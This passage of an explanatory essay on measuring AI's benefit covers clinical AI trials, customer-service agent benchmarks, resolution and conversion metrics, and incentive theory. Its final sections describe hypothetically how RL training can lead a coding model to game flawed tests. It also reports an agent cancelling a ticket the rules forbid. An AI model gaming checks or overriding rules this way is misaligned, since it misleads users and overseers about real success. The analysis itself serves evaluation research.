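| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | 1.71 | 1.25 to 2.34 |
| Correct use of antibiotics | 0.86 | 0.48 to 1.55 |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 | 0.55 to 1.08 |
| High patient satisfaction | 1.02 | 0.70 to 1.49 |

The first two results come from experts who reviewed the notes from 2,000 visits. They are evidence of better notes, but a tool that flags problems in notes could improve them without changing the care patients receive. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless consider the results strong evidence of better care. The trial found no detectable difference in prescriptions of antibiotics or malaria drugs, or in the treatment of high blood pressure. These comparisons covered fairly small groups (315 patients with a fever, for example), so they could have missed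 a real improvement.

After adjusting for the clinic and the clinical officer, the researchers estimated that the AI prevented five treatment failures per 1,000 patients, with a 95% interval from 13 fewer failures to one more. Preventing five would be worthwhile, since that is about a quarter of all failures, but the trial did not establish that the effect was real. The unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with AI (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), but this comparison can mislead because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585.

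The effect may have been weak partly because officers often disregarded the tool's advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and judged 918 of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 visits, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 716 visits.

The other reason is that about 98% of patients had no treatment failure anyway, which left little to improve. Hospital admissions and deaths would be more meaningful outcomes, but only 31 patients had either. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest difference in such rare events would take more than 100,000 patients. The two-week follow-up also excludes most long-term benefits, such as those from finding a heart defect in infancy, which could matter for decades.

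### Cancers found in screening, and cancers that would never have mattered

Breast screening allows a longer follow-up because the next scheduled screening is a natural date to look back from. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them spot cancers.

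Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial was designed to show that AI would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that criterion. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* reports that, in earlier results from the trial, AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. That is a substantial benefit for a health service even if women's health is unchanged.

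The numbers of cancers behind these percentages are more revealing. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the size of each group. Combined with the published rates, those sizes imply roughly these counts:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

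Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than screening without it, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards, so doctors diagnosed 65 more in total in the AI group. Random assignment should have given the groups about the same number of women with cancer. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 to 120, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. AI screening probably found some of the extra cancers early, before they would have appeared after the count ended, but others might never have appeared.

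*Overdiagnosis* is the detection of disease that would never have caused harm. Unlike a false positive, an overdiagnosed cancer is real, and a biopsy will confirm it. But it grows so slowly, or the patient has so few years left to live, that it would never have harmed her. She goes through treatment and worry for nothing. Nobody can identify her later, because once surgeons have removed a cancer, there is no way to see what it would have done.

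Overdiagnosis makes sensitivity look better, because a harmless cancer counts as a success if screening finds it but never turns up as a failure if screening misses it. Suppose that the AI group had really contained the same 355 cancers as the control group and that screening had missed 82 of them. Sensitivity would then be 273 out of 355, or 77%. About half of the improvement over 73.8% would disappear. (Cancers found early have the same effect on the calculation, although finding them may be useful.)

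Longer follow-up can help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis. If the AI only found cancers earlier, later screenings should find fewer in the AI group and the totals should converge, whereas overdiagnosis would leave a lasting gap. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for *in-situ* cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue and are more likely to be harmless. This counts against overdiagnosis as the whole explanation. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89), though Gommers and colleagues report this difference only descriptively.

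### Weighing correct diagnoses against false alarms

In the Swedish trial, finding more cancers did not mean more false alarms, since specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Other tools find more disease partly by flagging more people. *Net benefit* is a way of deciding whether the extra diagnoses are worth the extra alarms:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP - FP \times \frac{t}{1-t}}{n}$$

Here $TP$ is the number of true positives (sick people the tool flags), $FP$ is the number of false positives (healthy people it flags), and $n$ is the number of patients. The threshold $t$ is the risk of disease at which one would act, for example by having a biopsy.

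The threshold determines how much a false alarm counts. At a risk of exactly $t$, having the biopsy and not having it are equally good choices. The chance of a useful biopsy times its value must therefore equal the chance of a useless one times its harm:

$$t \times \text{value} = (1-t) \times \text{harm}$$

Rearranging this shows that the harm of a needless biopsy is $t/(1-t)$ times the value of a useful one. For someone who would act at a risk of 10%, that is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth, so nine needless biopsies do as much harm as one useful biopsy does good.

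Take two tools, each used on the same 1,000 patients:

| | True positives | False positives | Net benefit at t = 10% | Net benefit at t = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 60 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.055 |
| Tool B | 66 | 190 | 0.045 | 0.056 |

At a 10% threshold, tool A's net benefit is (60 − 100/9)/1,000 = 0.049, equivalent to 49 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients with no false alarms. Tool B makes six more correct diagnoses but raises 90 more false alarms, which cancel out ten correct diagnoses, so its net benefit is lower. At 5%, a false alarm counts for one-nineteenth of a correct diagnosis, and tool B is slightly better. The two are equal at 6.25%.

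People with different thresholds can therefore reasonably prefer different tools. Decision-curve analysis calculates net benefit across a range of thresholds to show at which thresholds each tool is better. *Toward Precision Colorectal Cancer Screening* suggests using it to choose which stool-test results should lead to a referral.

Net benefit does not solve the problem of overdiagnosis, because the formula counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a true positive. Suppose a third tool finds the same 66 cases as tool B but raises only 100 false alarms, as tool A does. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.055, clearly better than tool A's. But if all six extra cases were harmless, they should count as false positives, which lowers the third tool's net benefit to 0.048, slightly worse than tool A's.

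### More polyps, disputed benefit

AI-assisted colonoscopy has clearly increased detection, but experts still disagree about whether patients benefit. The AI marks possible polyps on the endoscopist's screen. The usual measure of success is the *adenoma detection rate*, the percentage of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues) summarises 44 randomised trials with more than 30,000 patients. AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. The share of colonoscopies that found advanced growths, which are more dangerous, rose only from 11.5% to 12.7%. The share that found polyps with no potential to become cancer, which aren't worth finding, rose from 28.8% to 34.0%.

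The gains don't always carry over to routine practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a three-month trial at Zhou's hospital, Stanford. The detection rate was 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without it, and her unit stopped using the system.

None of the 44 trials measured how many patients later developed or died of bowel cancer. Researchers therefore simulated ten years of follow-up for people in their sixties. These are the estimates per 10,000 people:

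| Outcome | Without AI | With AI | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from bowel cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopies | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

If the central estimates are right, about 58 extra people need follow-up for each cancer that AI prevents. The extra follow-up is much more certain than the prevented cancers.

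In earlier studies, patients whose doctors had high detection rates were less likely to develop cancer. The simulation's estimate of 11 prevented cancers assumes that this relationship still holds when AI raises the detection rate. But a doctor with a high detection rate may be more careful in general and find more polyps of every size. NICE concluded that AI mostly adds small adenomas, which are less likely to become cancer, and that its effect on large ones is uncertain. Finding an extra adenoma with AI may therefore prevent less cancer than the simulation assumes.

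More optimistic assumptions lead to much larger estimated benefits. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* describes an American simulation that projected 7,194 fewer cancers and 2,089 fewer deaths nationally. These figures depend on the assumption that the higher detection rates would persist over repeated screenings and prevent cancer in the long term.

Expert panels have reached different conclusions about computer-aided colonoscopy from much the same evidence. *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), a guideline in the BMJ, made a weak recommendation against routine use. Bretthauer and colleagues, writing for the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy, made a weak recommendation in favour after a vote of 13 to 6. The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation. NICE allows the health service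 in England to use six of the tools for four years while their makers collect more evidence, including on cancers that appear after a colonoscopy.

The BMJ and European panels agree that the benefits are small and uncertain and that the burdens are real. They differ mainly over what a well-informed patient would want. The European panel gave more weight to a possible reduction in cancer and deaths, and the BMJ panel gave more weight to avoiding needless follow-up, anxiety and overdiagnosis. The European recommendation also covers only screening and surveillance, while the BMJ guideline includes patients with symptoms. Better detection data alone wouldn't settle the disagreement, though a trial that counted cancers would make it easier to resolve.

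### Whether doctors get worse without the AI

Using AI may also change how well doctors work without it, as the unaided exams tested for students. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared about three months before the change with about three months after it:

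| Period | AI during the colonoscopy? | Colonoscopies | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points after AI was introduced (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). As the last row shows, the result for AI therefore depends on the comparison. The detection rate with AI was 2.9 points higher than the rate without AI in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than the rate before AI was introduced. Neither difference was statistically significant, and only the second comparison allows for the possibility that AI has affected the doctors.

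Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the randomised trials may overstate the benefit for the same reason. If doctors in those trials had already become used to AI, their colonoscopies without it may have been worse than normal. Zhou replies that the idea is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before.

AI did not necessarily cause the fall in detection that followed its introduction. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, mainly because Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. In Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could have lowered detection through fatigue or lack of time. The study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting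 the bowel, so it can't rule this out.

The patients' median age also fell from 62 to 59, and doctors found adenomas more often in patients over 60 (35.6%) than in younger ones (14.8%). But the later group included more men, who have more adenomas. The fall in adenoma detection remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and for whether patients were under 60, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed, from 0.062 to 0.063, so it isn't clear that doctors missed more of the polyps that matter most.

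Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose their skill in three months. They may just have changed their habits, for example by searching less carefully because they had come to expect the AI to point things out. The effect on patients would be the same either way, but a lapse in attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

Another study found no fall in doctors' detection performance at a centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023, but it was also observational. A randomised trial could test the effect directly by giving some doctors AI for several months and others none, then comparing how many adenomas the two groups find without it.

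## Completed purchases, bookings and support requests

A purchase or booking leaves a record in a company's database, and a program can compare that record with the one that should be there. This is much easier than checking whether a diagnosis improved a patient's health, which can take years.

### Checking a transaction against a database

The best-known test of this kind is τ-bench (pronounced "tau-bench"), which Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched in June 2024. An AI agent handles support requests for an airline or a shop, with a rule book and tools for looking up and changing records, while another language model plays the customer. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which describes the latest version, explains that an agent succeeds by updating the database correctly, however convincing the conversation sounds.

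OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* sets out how the scoring works for the airline tasks. (OpenRouter is a service that passes users' requests on to models from many providers.)

1. Each task comes with a reference solution, which lists the changes a perfect agent would make and anything it must tell the customer.
2. The agent and the simulated customer talk until the customer ends the conversation. A run that reaches 200 steps scores zero.
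3. The checker makes the reference changes in a fresh copy of the database.
4. It then computes a *hash* of each database, a short code that differs if any record differs, and compares the two.
5. It also searches the agent's messages for the required text.

The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. In one task, a customer wants five business-class reservations downgraded to economy and asks how much this saves. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made all five changes correctly but reported a saving of $14,965 instead of $23,553, so it scored 0. But the text search looks for "23553", so it would also wrongly fail an agent that gave the exact figure of $23,552.50.

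Scores vary widely between types of task:

| Task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom support | 99.1% | JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 |
| Airline support | 80.0% | GPT-5.1 |
| Banking support | 51.3% | Qwen3.8 Max |
| Building a support agent | 23.9% | Claude Opus 5 |

The telecom score, from Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark*, is close to the maximum. The airline score is OpenRouter's, from November 2026. The order near the top of its list means little, because 39 of the 141 entries are within five points of the leader and a model's score often varies by two or three points between runs.

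The banking tasks are harder because the agent has to find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced the tasks in March, when the best agents succeeded about 25.5% of the time. Three models now score above 50% on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*. Finding the documents was only part of the difficulty, since Sierra reports that at launch, giving agents exactly the right ones raised success to just 40%.

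The last row covers a different job, building a support agent. In *τ^τ-Bench*, Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) gave an AI acting as developer a business's records and a client to consult. Simulated customers then tested the agent it built.

All four scores measure the assistant on its own, so they don't show how much better off a customer is than if she had used the website or talked to a person on the phone.

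### Errors in the answer keys

A database comparison can misgrade an agent if the reference solution is wrong. In *SABER*, an Amazon study, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked the original airline and retail tasks by hand and found many mistakes. In one airline task, the reference solution sends a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The rule book allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the reservation, which this customer doesn't want to do, so an agent that followed the rules would fail the task.

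Other tasks had several good outcomes, but only one was counted as correct. For example, in one reference solution the flight was booked with no checked bags, although three free bags would have been equally valid. Some instructions were too vague, such as a request to pay with "the credit card" from a customer who had two. Cuadron and colleagues estimate that the errors capped scores at roughly 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the shop tasks.

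They corrected the tasks and tested three models on both versions:

| Model | Original airline tasks | Corrected airline tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% |

GPT-5 went from last to first after the corrections. With only 50 tasks, the six-point spread in the original scores could easily be chance, but GPT-5's 20-point lead over Qwen3 in the corrected scores is less likely to be. Some of the improvement may have come from clearer instructions, which make a task easier as well as fairer. Sierra has since adopted many of the corrections.

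The original airline tasks also produced false accepts. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passed 35%. In some tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, but one that ignores the customer also passes because either way the database stays the same.

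The baseline for a score is therefore 38% rather than zero. Suppose an agent passes 80 of 100 tasks, including all 38 that an idle agent would pass. It has then passed 42 of the 62 tasks that required action, or 68%.

The problem persists in the newer airline tasks, where OpenRouter notes that an agent could pass a refusal task by refusing every request. One remedy would be to pair each forbidden request with an almost identical permitted one, such as the same cancellation by a customer who has insurance. Agents would get credit only for handling both correctly, so one that refused every request would score zero.

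False rejects also affect tests in which agents operate ordinary software and websites. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports an audit of 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and 15.3% of those scores were wrong (95% interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In most of these cases the agent had done the task, and in the rest the task was broken. The audit did not cover attempts scored as passes.

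The simulated customer can also make mistakes. OpenRouter lists cases in which it revealed its hidden instructions or ended the conversation before the agent had finished. Sierra's *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes a partial solution for the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can only report settings that exist on its simulated phone. Replacing the model that plays the customer also changes agents' scores, so results from different papers are hard to compare.

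### Success over repeated attempts

In one of OpenRouter's airline tasks, a customer asks to cancel a ticket that the rules don't allow anyone to cancel. GPT-4o mini correctly refused in one run. In another, it cancelled the ticket and promised a $208 refund.

Researchers measure this kind of unreliability with *pass^k*, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. If $p_t$ is the chance of success on task $t$, attempts are independent and there are $T$ tasks, then

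$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^k$$

An agent with an 80% chance on every task succeeds eight times in a row with probability $0.8^8 \approx 0.17$, or 17%. (A similar-looking measure, pass@k, gives credit if *any* of the $k$ attempts succeeds. For this agent, pass@8 is over 99.99%.)

An 80% average doesn't always imply 17%, though. Compare two agents:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
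| Chance of success | 80% on every task | 100% on four-fifths of tasks, 0% on the rest |
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Pass^8 | 17% | 80% |

Someone who asks agent B to change a flight and gets the right result can rely on it for the same request next time. With agent A, a user who has had five good results in a row still faces a 20% risk of failure on the next attempt. Both agents have the same average success rate, so users can't learn from it whether their past results predict future ones. But the two agents are equally risky for a customer who makes eight unrelated requests, because each has a 17% chance of getting all eight right.

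Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models five times on each task. They used the 26 of the original 50 airline tasks that had no known errors, along with a set of general research tasks. Their measure of consistency is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of the five runs that succeeded. It equals 1 if an agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and it falls towards 0 as results approach a coin toss. Consistency was low across the models and had improved much less than accuracy over two years.

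Princeton HAL's companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, gives results for individual agents. The most reliable agent had an accuracy of 83.1% and a consistency of 0.77, while the next had 78.5% and 0.50. If the second agent had been equally likely to succeed at every task, its consistency over five runs would have averaged about 0.46. It was therefore close to that case, while the first agent more often got the same result each time it repeated a task. The 4.6-point difference in accuracy reflects little of this difference in consistency. High consistency isn't always good, since one agent scored 0.69 largely by failing the same tasks repeatedly.

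Some benchmarks now count only repeated success. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 80 tasks in its data-analysis test five times and counts a task as solved only if all five answers are correct. This standard suits work that nobody checks. When a person reviews the result before using it, an occasional failure requires a second attempt, and the average success rate is a fairer measure.

### What companies count as a resolved request

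Real support desks count resolved issues because they don't have a reference solution for each customer. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) used this measure in *Generative AI at Work* to study 5,172 support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies, which workers could use or ignore. Workers with access resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced became slightly faster but gave slightly worse support.

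Issues resolved per hour is a good measure of a worker's output, but it combines speed with success. Suppose a worker handles three customers an hour and resolves 80% of their issues, or 2.4 an hour. With an assistant, she handles four and resolves 70%, or 2.8. Her output has risen by 17%, but each customer is less likely to get help, and the number of unresolved issues has doubled from 0.6 to 1.2 an hour. In the study, the share of issues resolved rose slightly, but the hourly figure alone could not have ruled out a fall.

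When an AI agent handles the whole conversation, its vendor also has to decide when an issue counts as resolved. Intercom, which sells a support agent called Fin, distinguishes two kinds of resolution in *Autonomous Resolution*. A "hard" resolution usually requires the customer to confirm that the problem is solved, while a "soft" one requires only that the customer leave without asking for more help.

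Intercom counts a conversation with its AI agent, Fin, as resolved if the customer clicks "that helped" or leaves without replying, according to a support engineer who answered Kelsea's question *What is considered a good Fin resolution rate?* on Intercom's forum. He said 30–50% was a good rate to begin with. Intercom applies the same rule to billing. In bosbeest's thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, it withdrew an earlier statement that it wouldn't charge for a conversation if a human colleague replied after Fin. It charges when the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help.

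A customer who stops replying may have received an answer that worked, but she may also have given up or decided to phone. Lo Wright, an Intercom customer, complained about this in *Assumed resolved conversations often unresolved*, though a forum post can't show how common the problem is. According to the post *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), Intercom deducts a resolution if the customer later reopens the conversation, but this misses anyone who sends an email three days later instead.

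Suppose an AI agent handles 1,000 conversations, in which 200 customers confirm that it helped and 400 stop replying. If the company counts both groups as resolved, it reports a resolution rate of 60%. But if only 300 of the silent customers got what they needed, while 60 contacted the company another way and 40 gave up, the true rate is 50%, assuming the confirmations are right. Tracking repeat contacts would lower the reported rate to 54%, but would miss the 40 customers who gave up, who may be the worst served.

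*Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a feature request from Intercom's users, is now marked as released. A company would have to contact a random sample of silent customers to find those who gave up. For some support requests, it could check its own records instead, for example to see whether a promised refund went out.

Even an accurate resolution rate needs a comparison group, because many customers with simple questions would have found the answer on a help page. Comparing the AI's rate with that of human staff is unfair to the staff if the AI passes its difficult cases to them. A fair comparison would require randomly assigning incoming customers to the AI or the usual service and following all of them, including those the AI transfers.

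### Whether a sale helped the buyer

Online shops usually measure success by sales or by the *conversion rate*, the share of visitors who buy something. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised experiments with millions of users and products on a large cross-border shopping platform. Adding generative AI increased sales in most of the workflows they tested. The increase ranged from undetectable to 16.3%, depending on how much the AI added to what the company already did.

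Because of the random assignment, this is strong evidence that AI can cause more sales in the short term. The increase benefits sellers, but the benefit to shoppers could be larger or smaller. An assistant that answers a question about sizes may help someone buy a coat she will wear for years. It might also take the sale from another shop offering the same coat at the same price, in which case the platform gains the whole sale and the shopper gains almost nothing. Or it might persuade her to buy a coat she doesn't need.

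Assistants can also lead people to make bad choices, as Liang and colleagues' misleading chatbot and Spatharioti and colleagues' car-search tool did. A conversion rate would count the chatbot's unsuitable sales as successes.

Further measures can help to separate good sales from bad ones. Suppose that three groups of 100 shoppers are looking for a printer that works with their computer:

| | No assistant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
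|---|---|---|---|
| Bought a printer | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Suitable, kept it | 34 | 47 | 35 |
| Unsuitable, returned it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Unsuitable, kept it | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Average price paid | $110 | $105 | $140 |

Both assistants raise sales by 25%. But A leads to 13 more suitable purchases than no assistant, and B to only one more.

Returns give some warning about assistant B, since 12% of its buyers send their printer back, compared with 4% of A's. But only six of its 15 bad sales end in a return. Returning a printer takes time, and some shops charge for returns or don't allow them. Shoppers also change their minds and return products that suit them, so a return rate alone doesn't prove that the advice was good or bad.

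B's buyers also pay $35 more on average than A's, which is a loss unless they get a better printer. Comparing each purchase with the cheapest suitable product, as Liang and colleagues' scoring rule does, detects overpayment but gives no credit for extra quality, so a shopper who willingly pays more for a quieter printer would seem to have made a mistake.

Fit to need is the most direct test of the three and the hardest to carry out. It requires a record of what the shopper wanted, which researchers should make before the conversation. Otherwise, an assistant could persuade someone that she needs a photo printer, sell her one, and appear to have met her need.

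### When the better outcome is no transaction

Sometimes the best advice is not to buy. The shop may have nothing suitable, or the shopper may be able to repair what she already owns. A conversion rate counts such advice as a failure.

Scoring "no purchase" as correct in these cases is an improvement, but an assistant that never sells anything will then often be right, which is the problem Zhu and colleagues found. Giving each outcome a value, as Liang and colleagues did, is better. Suppose 100 shoppers each consider a $110 product. It is worth $150 to 60 of them, who would each gain $40 by buying it, and only $20 to the other 40, who would each lose $90. Shoppers who buy nothing gain and lose nothing.

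| Assistant | Suitable sales | Unsuitable sales | Conversion rate | Correct outcomes | Total value to shoppers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells to everyone | 60 | 40 | 100% | 60% | −$1,200 |
| Sells to nobody | 0 | 0 | 0% | 40% | $0 |
| Gives mostly good advice | 50 | 2 | 52% | 88% | $1,820 |

Only the last column ranks all the assistants correctly. The conversion rate puts the most harmful one first. Counting correct outcomes puts the third assistant first, but still ranks selling to everyone above selling to nobody, because it counts a $90 loss and a missed $40 gain as equally bad.

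Advising against a purchase earns zero in this scheme, but its benefit appears in the comparison with shoppers who had no assistant. Suppose that without an assistant, 45 people would have made a suitable purchase and 15 an unsuitable one, for a total value of $450. The third assistant then benefits shoppers by $1,370, even though it reduces the conversion rate from 60% to 52%. Of this benefit, $200 comes from five more suitable purchases and $1,170 from 13 fewer unsuitable ones.

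Pausing before a transaction can also improve the outcome. Cuadron and colleagues had a second model intercept any change to the database and ask the simulated customer to confirm it. This raised Qwen3-Thinking's success rate on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%. A measure that rewarded short conversations would have penalized the extra questions.

In customer service, a refusal may be correct for the company but disappointing for the customer. An agent that correctly denies a refund under an airline's cancellation rules protects the airline's revenue but doesn't help the passenger. Passing a refusal task therefore shows that the agent served the airline as instructed, but benefit to the passenger needs a separate measure.

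An agent can sometimes serve both the customer and the airline by offering an alternative. In another of OpenRouter's tasks, a customer wants to remove one of two passengers from a reservation, which the airline's rules forbid. The expected solution is to move both passengers to a cheaper fare and refund $5,244. The checker correctly fails both an agent that breaks the rules by making the requested change and one that simply refuses, leaving the customer without a refund she could have had.

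## What happens when success becomes the target

A checker that makes mistakes can still be a fair measure of success if nobody acts on its results, but often somebody does. AI developers use reinforcement learning to make a model repeat whatever earned a reward, and for coding tasks the reward can be based on passing a test suite. Companies also pay for AI by results. Intercom, for example, charges for each conversation it counts as resolved. Both arrangements favour whatever passes the check, including work that the checker passes by mistake.

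Suppose a coding model usually makes an honest attempt, which is correct half the time. The tests pass 20% of wrong programs and fail 10% of correct ones, so 55% of honest attempts pass. In 1% of its attempts, the model instead exploits a flaw in the tests, which always passes and never does what the user wanted. Suppose too that after each round of training, the model uses each approach in proportion to the passes it produced in the last round:

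| Rounds of training | Attempts that exploit the flaw | Pass rate | True success rate | Share of passes that are false accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 55% | 50% | 20% |
| 5 | 17% | 63% | 42% | 40% |
| 10 | 80% | 91% | 10% | 90% |

Anyone who saw only the pass rate would think the training was going well. The example leaves out that real training also improves honest attempts. If honest attempts passed 95% of the time, the exploit would have little advantage, and its share would still be under 2% after ten rounds.

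### When a loss looks like a gain

An assistant trained this way can mislead a comparison between people who have it and people who don't. The earlier correction for test errors assumed that the tests make the same errors for both groups. Now suppose that 50% of programmers truly succeed alone and only 45% succeed with the assistant. The tests still fail 10% of correct programs in both groups, but they pass 20% of the wrong programs people write alone and 40% of those written with the assistant. The observed success rate without the assistant is still 55%. With the assistant, it is

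$$0.45 \times 0.9 + 0.55 \times 0.4 = 0.625.$$

A true loss of five points looks like a gain of 7.5.

With $p$ for true success, $a$ for the false-accept rate, $b$ for the false-reject rate, and subscripts 0 and 1 for the groups without and with the assistant, the observed difference splits into two parts:

$$q_1 - q_0 = (1-a_0-b)(p_1-p_0) + (a_1-a_0)(1-p_1)$$

The first part is the true change, which the checker's errors shrink from −5 points to −3.5. The second is the extra false accepts, which add 11 points (20% of the 55% of programs that are wrong). A rise in the false-accept rate from 20% to about 26% would be enough to cancel the measured loss.

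Auditing each group's passing programs separately would reveal the problem. Reviewers should find that about 82 of every 100 are correct when people worked alone, but only about 65 when they had the assistant. A larger study would only estimate the wrong number more precisely. Correcting both groups' scores with the unassisted group's error rates would make matters worse, raising the apparent gain from 7.5 points to nearly 11.

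### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have studied a similar problem in pay. In the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, set out, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure only some of them. Pay consists of a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured output. If the employer can measure the first of two tasks perfectly and the second not at all, and the worker puts some effort into both, the best bonus rate is

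$$\alpha = B_1 - B_2\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}$$

Here $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the value to the employer of slightly more effort on each task. $C_{12}$ is how much more tiring further effort on the second task becomes as the worker does more of the first, and $C_{22}$ is how much more tiring it becomes as the worker does more of the second task itself. If work on the first task doesn't make the second more tiring, $C_{12}$ is zero and the bonus should equal the full value of the measured work. The larger $C_{12}$ is, the smaller the bonus should be.

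In an extreme case, it is best to offer no bonus at all. Suppose a builder will happily work 40 hours for a fixed wage and doesn't mind how he divides them between speed and care. The value of the job is the hours spent on speed multiplied by the hours spent on care. The homeowner asks him to spend 20 hours on each, so the value is 400. Then she offers a bonus for finishing early. Every hour on care now costs him money, so he puts all his time into speed, and the value falls to zero.

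This result weakens when doing one task makes the other easier. If teaching basic skills helps with teaching reasoning, $C_{12}$ is negative and a bonus for basic skills should be *larger*. The result also weakens when the employer can monitor quality or give the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial building contracts often reward timely completion, while home-remodelling contracts rarely do, because commercial buyers can specify and check quality more easily.

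The fixed-wage solution has no counterpart in reinforcement learning. A builder on a fixed wage may still do careful work, but a model that gets the same reward for everything learns nothing from that reward. Developers therefore need a better reward or a different kind of training.

### Optimising an incomplete measure

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the rewards given to AI systems with employment contracts, since neither can specify everything that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses what happens when a system keeps optimising a measure that leaves something out.

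Their model describes the world by a list of attributes that people value. More of each is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually means reducing another. The system maximizes a measure that includes only some of the attributes. They prove that, under certain conditions on people's preferences and the limits on resources, people's welfare eventually falls below any given level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

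Their example is a system that recommends posts to users. Welfare is the sum of four attributes, and the squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the measure includes only advertising revenue and engagement quality, and that no attribute can fall below zero. With made-up starting values, the system might take this path:

| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Community well-being | Measured score | True welfare |
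|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The incomplete measure works well at first because the two attributes it includes are the scarcest. After the middle row, it does harm, and the change is not visible in the measured score.

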